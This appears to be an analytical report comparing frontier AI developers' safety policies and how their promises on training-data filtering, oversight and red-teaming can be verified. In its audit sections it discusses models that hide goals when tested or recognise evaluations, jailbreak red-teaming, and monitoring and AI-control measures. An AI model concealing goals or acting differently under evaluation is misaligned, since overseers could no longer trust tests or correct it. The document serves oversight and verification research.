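# What AI developers promise about training data, oversight and red-teaming, and how to check it

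## The published safety policies and the three practices they are compared on

A frontier AI safety policy sets out how a company that builds advanced AI models will assess and limit severe risks from those models. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Companies also call these documents safety frameworks. Anthropic's is titled the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

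Anthropic (2023) wrote the first such policy to address risks as large as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model would directly cause and that would not happen without it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Some, such as Nvidia's and Cohere's, also cover unlawful discrimination.

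Among other things, companies promise to control what goes into the training data, to oversee models that may come to outperform their overseers, and to attack their own models to find weaknesses before somebody else does. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such promises are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

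### How the policies arose

The idea came from outside the companies. In 2023 the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing a scheme for "responsible scaling", and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. Version 1.0 of its policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Someone who worked on the idea with METR later explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first goal was to create a forcing function. If a company has said in writing that it is unsafe to train a model with certain abilities until certain protections exist, it has a reason to build them quickly.

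In version 1.0, Anthropic's central promise was to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet its own safety requirements. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

Governments were moving at the same time. In September 2023 the UK's Technology Secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The answers came out on 27 October. The request covered nine areas, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists as follows:

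1. responsible capability scaling (managing risk as models grow more capable)
2. model evaluations and red teaming
3. model reporting and information sharing
4. security controls, including securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
5. a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
6. identifiers of AI-generated material
7. prioritising research on risks posed by AI
8. preventing and monitoring model misuse
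9. data input controls and audits (finding and removing training data likely to make a model more dangerous)

Of the nine headings, one covers red-teaming and another covers training data, but none covers oversight of models that people cannot fully check. The eighth comes closest, but it concerns people who misuse a model. Many leading companies had already promised the practices under six of the headings in July 2023, including red-teaming.

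The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six companies that responded: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's list of the published responses includes a seventh, Inflection. The government offered its nine processes as a point of reference and said explicitly that they were not policy that companies had to enact.

A broader set of promises followed on 21 May 2024, when the UK government and the Republic of Korea announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories would publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They would also assess risks across a model's life, including "as appropriate, before and during training" (quoted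 in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*).

The companies promised to be open about how they carried all this out, but they may withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would give away business secrets out of proportion to what society would gain. Even then, they are expected to show the withheld details to trusted parties such as their home governments. A company that would rather not describe its training data can easily use this exception.

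Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve had published a policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

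The policies change often. Anthropic's has had nine versions in under three years, five of them since February 2026. The current one, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after one of its models came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack ability. A quotation from a safety policy is therefore of little use without a version number. METR's comparison, which is a year old, quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

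### The if-then design

Most of the policies share a basic design, which Anthropic calls conditional or "if-then" commitments. Each developer names a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, and the safeguards it will have in place once a model reaches that level. It then tests its models against the threshold.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. If a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, Anthropic will keep protections in place for that model. These include classifiers (separate models that detect and block dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, continual red-teaming, and security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic first turned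 these protections on in May 2025.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, and the higher one requires safeguards earlier. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The weak point of an if-then commitment is deciding whether the "if" has been met. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, and gave biology as its example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either, and the slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.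 That was probably the right decision, but it means that "the model has crossed the threshold" can be a company's judgement about its own product rather than the measurement an outsider might expect.

### The three practices in the life of a model

Developers make a model in stages. They gather a very large amount of text and other material and train the model on it (pretraining). They then train it further on smaller datasets and on feedback about its answers, which shapes how it behaves (fine-tuning). They test the result, release it, and monitor it in use. The three practices apply at different stages.

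The first practice is **data input controls**, the UK government's term for choosing sources, auditing the data, removing some of it, and letting outsiders inspect it. The removal step is called data filtering, and an automatic classifier usually does it because pretraining datasets are too large for people to read. A model that has never seen instructions for growing a pathogen should have less dangerous information to output, however cleverly someone prompts it. Developers can also filter the data that customers supply for fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for filtering that data for harmfulness wherever the company offered automated fine-tuning.

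**Scalable oversight**, the least familiar of the three practices, is a family of methods meant to help people supervise AI work that is hard for them to judge. Much of fine-tuning depends on somebody judging whether an answer is good. This works for a short summary, but a reviewer of a long proof or a large piece of software may be unable to tell a correct result from one that merely looks correct. Scalable oversight methods often use other models to help. For example, one model might criticise another's answer or break a task into pieces small enough for a person to check.

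Oversight continues after training, when developers monitor a model's outputs, actions or written reasoning. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy includes a plan, called "eyes on everything", to log all critical activity in the company's AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, including those caused by its own AI systems. Monitoring is easier than judging difficult work. For example, a monitor can detect that a model has deleted files it should not have touched, even if nobody can tell whether the model's research is sound.

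**Red-teaming** means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures. Testers typically look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past the safeguards. Companies do most of this before release, and some continue afterwards through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. In adversarial training, a related practice, the developer trains the model on attacks that worked until it resists them. This is part of the training stage, even though the attacks often come from red-teaming an earlier version. Policies tend to mention the two practices together, but a promise to red-team a model does not commit the developer to adversarial training.

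### Where companies write their promises down

Nobody can learn what a company has promised on these practices from its safety policy alone. Three other kinds of document matter.

A safety policy applies to models that do not exist yet, while a system card describes the tests a developer ran on one model and the safeguards it applied. The developer publishes the card with the model. An older name is model card, and Anthropic's 2023 policy promised one for each significant new model. In California, a system card can also satisfy the state's requirement for a transparency report if it contains the required information (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

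A behaviour specification describes how a model should act, such as what it should refuse or whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Companies have also made pledges to governments, such as those to the White House in July 2023 and at Seoul the following year. These pledges are short, and many companies sign the same text.

The documents depend on one another. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises as part of its "eyes on everything" plan to look for training data that is out of line with its constitution, so the meaning of that promise depends on the constitution, which is its behaviour specification. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. One goal was to have, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method for finding jailbreaks at least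 as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026 in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, after comparing an automated system with several months of bug bounties. The safety policy includes the aim, but not the deadline or the result.

Sometimes the documents appear to disagree. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold in its policy for AI-accelerated AI research. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company judged that the model had not met that threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true. The card concerns a single model, while the filing is based on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Three weeks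 later the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, which is not one of the four kinds of document.

### Two questions about every promise

Whether a company keeps its promise and whether the promised practice works are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Anthropic drew this distinction in 2023, when it wrote that promising to red-team a model might not be enough at its higher safety levels. The company might have to show that its red team had tried to bring out catastrophic risks and failed. If a company hires a red team, gives it the promised month, and publishes the finding that nothing broke, it has kept its word, but readers still don't know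 whether the model is hard to break or the team was not very good.

Even the first question can be hard for an outsider to answer. At Bletchley four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. That case came to light because a second party was expecting access. Most promises involve no such party, and the evidence comes from the company. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI considers Anthropic's new Risk Reports, which the company plans to publish every three to six months, an improvement, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

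Self-reporting has some value. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The delay broke a rule but probably did no harm; Anthropic says the extra days made the tests better. The missing techniques are more worrying because a test without them can make a dangerous model look weaker than it is, though Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

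## How to tell whether a commitment can be checked

The first question about a company's promise is whether anyone could tell if it was kept. Brundage, Avin and colleagues raised this question for the AI industry in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), three years before the first safety policy appeared. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely, without necessarily proving them.

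Brundage and colleagues give sample claims that range from fairly precise to very vague. A promise to "adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" at least refers to a document, but an outsider could not show that a company had broken a promise to act in line with society's interests. They thought vagueness was perhaps the most serious obstacle to checking what developers say. They also adopted the practice, used in nuclear and aviation engineering, of separating a claim from the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. AI companies now publish a lot of evidence, but the connecting argument is usually the weak part.

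### Five questions

Five questions turn this idea into a test for a single sentence of a safety policy:

1. Does the company name an act, a trigger, a standard and a date?
2. Does keeping the promise leave a record?
3. Who may inspect the record, and how much may they see?
4. Would the record look different if the claim were false?
5. Does a breach, or a change of wording, become public and cost the company anything?

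The wording of a commitment comes first because every other check depends on it. Anthropic could admit in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late only because its policy set a three-month interval. The phrase "as appropriate" sets no deadline that a company could miss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies use that phrase, along with "may consider", for decisions as large as pausing development.

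Some promises leave records almost automatically. A red-teaming exercise produces transcripts, and a data filter can log what it removed. A promise to "prioritise" something may leave no record.

People most often forget to ask whether the record would look different if the claim were false. A test result supports a claim only to the extent that the result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If a safe model passes a test 99 times in 100 and an unsafe one passes 98 times in 100, a pass provides almost no evidence that the model is safe, however carefully the company ran the test and however much it wrote about it.

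Anthropic publicizes changes to its commitments better than most developers do. It keeps a changelog and posts marked-up comparisons for its smaller revisions, though not for the complete rewrite of February 2026. When a company keeps no such log, Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened promise. However, if an employee reports a breach and Anthropic confirms it and finds a material safety risk, the company promises to notify its board promptly but says only that it "may" tell the public.

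A developer that breaks a commitment mostly risks damage to its reputation. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Anthropic handles the California law in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy might not be a breach of the framework that the law covers.

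### Process, outcome and absence claims

How much a record can show depends on the kind of claim. In a process claim, the company says it took some step, such as attacking a model for a month before release. In an outcome claim, it says the step achieved a measured result, such as fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeding. In an absence claim, it says the model lacks some property, such as a hidden goal.

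An inspector can settle a process claim with a dated record and some confidence that nobody forged it. For an outcome claim, the inspector also has to know whether the test was fair, which depends on who the attackers were, how long they had, and who decided what counted as success. For an absence claim, the inspector has to justify concluding that no failure exists from the fact that nobody found one.

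If 1,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failure, the true failure rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000, because a rate that high would have produced at least one failure about 95% of the time. That is a good outcome claim, but it holds only for requests chosen in the same way and for a model that behaves the same in a test as it does elsewhere. Attackers do not choose their requests at random, and a model that recognised the test could behave well on all 1,000 requests but fail more often outside it.

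The order of difficulty assumes that the inspector has equal access in each case. Members of the public can try to jailbreak a released model, but they can't see whether its developer filtered the training data. For them, an outcome claim about a product can be easier to check than a process claim about its training. Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is also much easier than showing that it lacks one, because a single demonstration is enough to prove the ability exists.

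Companies do make absence claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. Misalignment here means that a model has goals or tendencies its developer did not intend. The company bases the claim on experience with its earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of the training it actually used, and an assessment of the models themselves. It rates misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds alone.

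The honest way to state the claim is as a probability. But several verdicts of "unlikely" support a verdict of "very unlikely" only if their grounds are at least partly independent. If one blind spot could undermine several of those grounds at once, each adds much less to the others. One possible blind spot, which Anthropic lists among its own limitations, is that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

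### What an inspector may see

"Independent experts tested the model" can mean almost anything until somebody says what the experts had in front of them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor sends inputs to the system and sees the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or the activity of some of its artificial neurons.
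- **White-box:** the auditor has the full system, including the weights, and can fine-tune it.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor gets information about how the developer made and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

White-box access allows much stronger attacks than black-box access, and fine-tuning can bring out dormant abilities that ordinary questions miss. Black-box results can also mislead, because a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without correcting the flaw behind them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives evidence about how the actual system behaves.

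Which of the four kinds of access an auditor needs depends on the promise. Checking a red-teaming promise requires access to the model and its safeguards, checking a data promise requires the data, and checking a monitoring promise requires logs and records of what staff did when an alarm went off. One kind of access does not always include another. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, an auditor with all of a model's weights still needs outside-the-box access to evaluate its training data.

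*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank how much confidence a whole audit provides. Each level combines several kinds of access.

| Level | Length | Access to models | Evidence about training | Can it catch deliberate deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with some safeguards switched off | Written statements from the company | No; auditors take most statements at face value |
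| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems | Samples of logs and parts of the training data | Unlikely, though it can catch negligence and cherry-picked results |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models | The training data and detailed logs | It aims to |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights and deployment settings, with tamper-evident logging | The training data, with technical verification | It should rule out any deception that matters |

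In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment, and the two highest levels possibly in 2027. AAL-1 is poorly suited to checking data input controls, because an outside auditor can attack the model directly but has to accept the company's word about the training. A promise about training data can therefore pass an AAL-1 audit without anyone outside the company having looked at any documents.

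Anthropic's current policy offers narrower access in some ways. The company must commission an outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, can also request a review. The reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, but the report is the company's own account of its work, and the company does not promise them the underlying logs or data. About once a year, another outside party will check whether the company followed its main procedures. That review covers only process claims ("procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes").

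### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) of Lexsi Labs argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the problem reaches well beyond company policies. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence offered cannot support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true, but people rely on it more than the evidence warrants.

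A model that conceals a goal whenever it is tested produces the same test record as a model that never had the goal, so the record cannot verify a developer's claim that its model has no such goal. More tests of the same kind do not help, and neither does a better-run red team, unless it finds a situation in which the concealment fails.

They define an "audit gap" as the difference between the access that a rule's accepted evidence requires and the access that independent checkers can get. They rated 21 laws, codes and other instruments red, amber or green. Red means that checkers lack the necessary access at scale, amber means that a controlled-access arrangement could close the gap, and green means that checkers can routinely do the checks. They rated three instruments red: California's SB 53, its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, and a group of articles in the EU AI Act that includes the one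 on human oversight. They rated sixteen amber, including the safety policies of the AI companies, which they counted as one instrument. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit for narrower properties, was part green and part amber. They gave a United Nations resolution no colour.

This coding is weaker than the argument it supports. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal text. They describe one of those four, SB 53, as having no civil penalties, but Stelling and colleagues cite the section of the law that sets the fines.

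The colours also do not follow from the definition. Eight of the amber instruments assume only black-box access, which checkers already have, so by the stated rule they should be green. SB 53 and South Korea's AI law assume the same access as each other, yet one is red and the other amber. The worked explanation for SB 53 suggests that they graded it by the access needed to verify the safety claim itself, rather than the access assumed by the evidence the law accepts. That is arguably a better basis for grading, but it means the totals of three red and sixteen amber reflect judgements about the claims rather than the gap as they define it.

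They also rank documents below model internals on a single scale of access, and wrongly credit this ranking to Casper and colleagues, who proposed no such order. For a promise about training data, documents can easily rank above model internals.

None of this affects the central argument, which is deliberately narrow. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for assessing bias and robustness to specified inputs, and for showing that a model has some ability. They object to using such tests as proof that a powerful model has no hidden objectives or will not deceive.

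The two researchers argue that the success of testing and structured safety arguments in aviation and medicine may not carry over to frontier AI. Engineers know fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and physics and chemistry limit what those products can do, but nobody has a comparable list of failures for frontier AI. That seems right, at least for now.

Another reply comes from research on AI control, which aims to restrict and monitor a model so tightly that the risk stays low even if the model has bad goals. Seth and Sankarapu say that this answers a different question. They are right, but that difference is much of the appeal for anyone who has to check a promise. A red team can test "our safeguards would stop this model from deleting its logs" by trying to get past the safeguards, but it can't test "this model does not want to delete its logs" that way. For the test to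 be reliable, the red team has to be about as resourceful as the model.

They propose examining the model's internal activity, for instance with a simple classifier called a linear probe. In one set of tests they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Running a probe requires internal access that outside checkers rarely have, and the results can mislead because the probe may track something that merely accompanies deception. They call this the strongest objection to their proposal. To address it, they would require agreement among three methods: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the pass marks in advance, and the checker would publish the result either way.

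Even this would not verify the claims that worry Seth and Sankarapu most. Their proposed trial accepts only claims that a model reliably does a specific thing in a specific context, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon, so a bare statement that a model has no hidden objectives would not qualify. If the trial fails, they want governments to narrow what companies are asked to substantiate, which might be sensible even if the trial succeeds.

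### Three promises put to the test

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a sentence on each of the three practices, and they hold up very differently.

In its red-teaming commitment, Anthropic gives an act and a standard (outdoing "the collective abilities of the participants" in its bug bounties) but no date. The trigger is also unclear, because the commitment appears beside the threshold for automated AI research, which the company's own November documents treat in two different ways. The Roadmap added a deadline, narrowed the goal to chemical and biological weapons, and made a written comparison the test.

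The comparison left a good record. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against three generations of its classifiers, using the same eight bounty questions that human participants had tackled. The attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 pairings and tied in the other, taking 24 to 48 hours where the bounties had taken weeks to months. The humans could have won, so the record would have looked different if the claim were false. But Anthropic both ran and judged the contest, and the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the goal also named chemical ones. An outside tester could repeat the exercise with little more than black-box access, if the company allowed it. The result shows how good the attackers are but does not establish that the safeguards are hard to break.

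On oversight, Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk. Anybody can easily check whether a report has appeared on schedule and whether it covers monitoring, and the August report has a long appendix on it. But the promise sets no standard for how well the monitoring must work. If the monitoring missed half of what it should catch, and nobody at the company knew, the report could read the same. The company also promises to keep its practices in line with the description or report noteworthy deviations, and that would be worth checking against the logs.

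The commitment on data in the "eyes on everything" plan is the weakest. Anthropic promises to look for "training processes or data that are out of line with the public Constitution", but does not say how much data it must search, how often, or what counts as out of line. According to a footnote, the whole column of plans is an overview of commitments made elsewhere.

A related Roadmap goal was more precise. By 1 October 2026, Anthropic would run an oversight process on a representative sample of its post-training data (the data used after pretraining) and describe the process in its Risk Reports. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It had run the process, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A later repeat again flagged nothing.

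To its credit, the company published all this. But a check that flags nothing is what one would expect if the data were clean, and also what one would expect if the check could not see the problem. The goal covered only inconsistencies "in ways that Claude itself can detect", so the second possibility is a live one. The standard remedy is to plant some known errors and count how many the check finds. With that added, the promise might read as follows (the numbers are only for illustration):

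> Every three months we will draw a random sample of 10,000 items from the post-training data of each model we have released. An outside reviewer, whom we will name, will plant 200 items that conflict with our constitution in the copy of the sample we check, without telling us which they are. Within 30 days we will publish how many of the 200 our check caught, how many real items it flagged, and what we did about them. The reviewer may inspect the sample and the log, and will publish a separate account. If we miss a round or catch fewer than 180 of the planted items, we will announce it within 14 days and release no new model until a repeat check succeeds.

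An outsider could catch the company breaking this commitment. It is still an outcome claim about the check and doesn't guarantee that the data are clean, because the reviewer can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Someone would also have to verify that the sample came from the training data, using the deeper access of AAL-2 and above or perhaps cryptographic methods.

Precise commitments also have drawbacks. Anthropic said the three-month testing interval that had exposed its late tests was too short for good work, because its teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. The company extended the interval to six months in the next version of its policy. A critic could reasonably call that a loosening, and could identify exactly what changed because both numbers are published.

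## What the policies say about training data

Safety policies promise very little about training data. Anthropic's current policy does not mention removing hazardous documents from the data, and OpenAI lists that step only as an example of something it might do. In October 2023, the UK government described in some detail what a developer could do with its data, and that description is a useful yardstick.

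### The UK government's yardstick

Training data was not among the subjects on which leading companies had made promises in July 2023. The UK government added it, along with the monitoring of misuse, because it thought that managing the risks would probably take more than the companies had already offered. It proposed four groups of practice:

1. Before collecting data, the developer works out which laws apply, including copyright and privacy law, and avoids gathering more than it needs.
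2. Before training, it audits the data with classifiers and human reviewers, and documents what it finds.
3. After the audit, it acts on the results, for example by removing harmful material or by adding data that the set lacks.
4. It invites outsiders to assess the data and shares information from its own audits.

Developers would audit training data for information that could make a model more dangerous, such as material on weapons manufacturing or terrorism, and for private information, biased data, abusive content and misinformation. Of these, only the material on weapons and similar hazards has much to do with the severe risks that safety policies address. A company that removed phone numbers and hate speech but kept every paper on nerve agents could truthfully say that it filters its training data, so a promise to filter means little unless the company specifies which hazardous material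 it removes.

The government wanted developers to audit fine-tuning data as well as pretraining data, because fine-tuning has a disproportionate effect on how a model behaves. It also suggested auditing the datasets customers supply for fine-tuning, and consulting biosecurity experts, since others may not recognise passages that would help someone make a biological weapon.

An audit of training data can be useful even if the developer removes nothing. Before training there is no model to test, so the data is one of the few things a developer can examine to predict what the model will be able to do. If a later test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can search the data for what contributed to it.

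The government warned that leaving information out of a dataset "does not always prevent the AI system from reasoning about or discovering" it. For example, a model trained on thousands of ordinary microbiology papers may be able to work out a step that the filter removed. The government therefore described removal as an extra layer of defence, alongside measures such as fine-tuning and content filters.

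It did not propose a measure of success, and no single number would be enough. Suppose a pretraining dataset has 10 billion documents and 1 in 100,000 is hazardous. A filter that catches 99% of the hazardous documents still misses 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it removes 100 million harmless documents, about a thousand for every hazardous one it catches. An outsider judging the filter would need to know both rates, how the developer decided what was hazardous, and what the model could still do after training.

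### Filtering in the safety policies

METR identified nine elements common to the companies' policies, and none concerns training data. They include capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, and accountability. The closest is "deployment mitigations", which covers access limits and model changes that prevent misuse. OpenAI's policy mentions data filtering even though METR does not list it as a separate element, so other companies' policies may mention it too. Still, the list suggests that data controls were not a standard part of these policies in December 2025. By comparison, eleven of the twelve policies included security for model weights.

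The omission is surprising given the risks the companies chose to cover. Eleven of the twelve policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, cover chemical or biological weapons. Filtering probably makes most sense for this hazard, because the dangerous material is fairly specialised and most users would not miss it. Filtering suits some of the other risks less well. To keep a model from automating AI research, for example, a developer would have to remove a large part of computer science from its training data. Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI had no published policy to compare.

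Part of the explanation may be the if-then design, in which safeguards depend on tests of a trained model. By then the developer has already chosen the data, and changing it would mean training again. Effective filtering would also lower the model's test score, so the model might never reach the threshold for safeguards. Filtering therefore fits poorly among measures to take once a model has become dangerous. But a company could still promise to audit its data before every large training run, regardless of later test results.

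OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to committing to filter training data. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has an appendix of possible safeguards against malicious users, which includes "unlearning or training-data filtering to erase specific risk-enabling knowledge". Unlearning means training a model to lose knowledge it already has.

The entry does not commit OpenAI to filtering its training data. The company calls the appendix illustrative, not definitive, and notes that many of the techniques need further research. Its standard for safeguards against misuse requires it to address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Filtering is one of four suggested ways to support the first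 claim, so OpenAI could train a model on unfiltered data and still meet the standard by relying on the other methods.

The checks OpenAI suggests are also a poor way to test filtering. They are red-teaming, jailbreaks discovered in use, and results from bounties and benchmarks. These show whether somebody can get a harmful answer out of the system as a whole. If nobody can, the reason may be the filtered data, the model's training to refuse, or weak attackers. A better check would be to switch off the other safeguards and test whether the model has the information the filter was meant to keep out, ideally comparing it with a similar model trained without the filter.

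In its changelog, OpenAI describes a similar-sounding practice, re-running capability tests on a model with its safeguards in place, as a "flawed approach". The objection is fair when the safeguard is refusal, because a model that refuses will score badly on questions it could answer. It is much weaker when the safeguard is filtering training data, because filtering is meant to lower the score by removing the knowledge.

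The appendix also lists safeguards against a misaligned model. None of them involves choosing or filtering training data, although that data could plausibly affect a model's goals as well as its knowledge.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists training data among the assets that OpenAI protects from theft, along with model weights and customer data. Outside assessors examine this security, so they can check how well OpenAI guards its training data but not what the data contains. The fines under SB 53 apply to this framework, but it does not mention filtering, which OpenAI discusses in its voluntary document instead.

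Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentions filtering customers' fine-tuning data, which the first version called for. The protections it lists against known chemical and biological weapons are applied after pretraining. Anthropic does promise that its Risk Reports will describe the mitigations applied to each model and discuss how effective they are. If Anthropic filters hazardous text out of its pretraining data and counts this as a mitigation, the reports should describe it, unless the company redacts it.

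That leaves the "eyes on everything" plan to check training data against the constitution, and even this looks weaker in the detailed goals. In the policy, Anthropic lists this check alongside searches for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders. In the matching Roadmap goal, which has a target date of 1 January 2027, Anthropic (2026) names only security threats and insiders as things to look for, although it gives adherence to the constitution as one reason for keeping the logs. Both lists begin with "including", so the company may still intend to check the data. But an outsider assessing the goal in January 2027 could not easily count a missing data check as a failure.

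The more precise goal that Anthropic retired in October covered both text and rewards, the scores that teach a model during training which outputs to produce. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) still allowed the company to train on "additional guidelines and other training data" without publishing them, as long as they were in line with the constitution. Anthropic has kept only its plan to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a newer version. Only insiders know which version a model was trained on, although anyone can see when the public text changes.

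| Document | Data filtering | Target | Measure of success | Outside inspection of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, guidance (2023) | Recommended "where appropriate" | Weapons and terrorism, as well as private, biased, abusive or false material | None | Independent audits with protected access |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Optional example | "Risk-enabling knowledge" | Red-teaming and jailbreak results, none specific to the filter | None listed with the safeguard |
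| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not mentioned | None | None | None; assessors look at security |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Not mentioned; the company plans to search logs for bad data | Conflict with the constitution | None | None promised; reviewers receive the Risk Report |
| Anthropic, Roadmap goal retired in October 2026 | Not mentioned; the company audited a sample of post-training data | Conflict with the constitution | None | None; the company was to describe the process in its Risk Reports |

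### Where promises about data appear instead

The companies say more about data elsewhere, usually when someone asks. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, a set of answers prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit and first sent as a letter on 5 October 2023, has a section headed "Data input controls and audit". OpenAI's update for the same summit described progress on the promises it made in July 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents. Documents like these record what a company did or intended in October 2023, and an outsider cannot tell from them whether that is still true.

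In its voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, also from October 2023, the G7 asks developers to take appropriate data input measures and to protect personal data and intellectual property. A company can respond to this without discussing dangerous knowledge. On its Transparency Hub, where it matches its practices to the code, Anthropic (2025) reports that it takes technical measures to respect intellectual property, "including respecting robots.txt", and refers readers to its privacy pages. Robots.txt is a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Anthropic's answer covers whose data it takes, but a site that allows crawlers can still contain a page on making a toxin.

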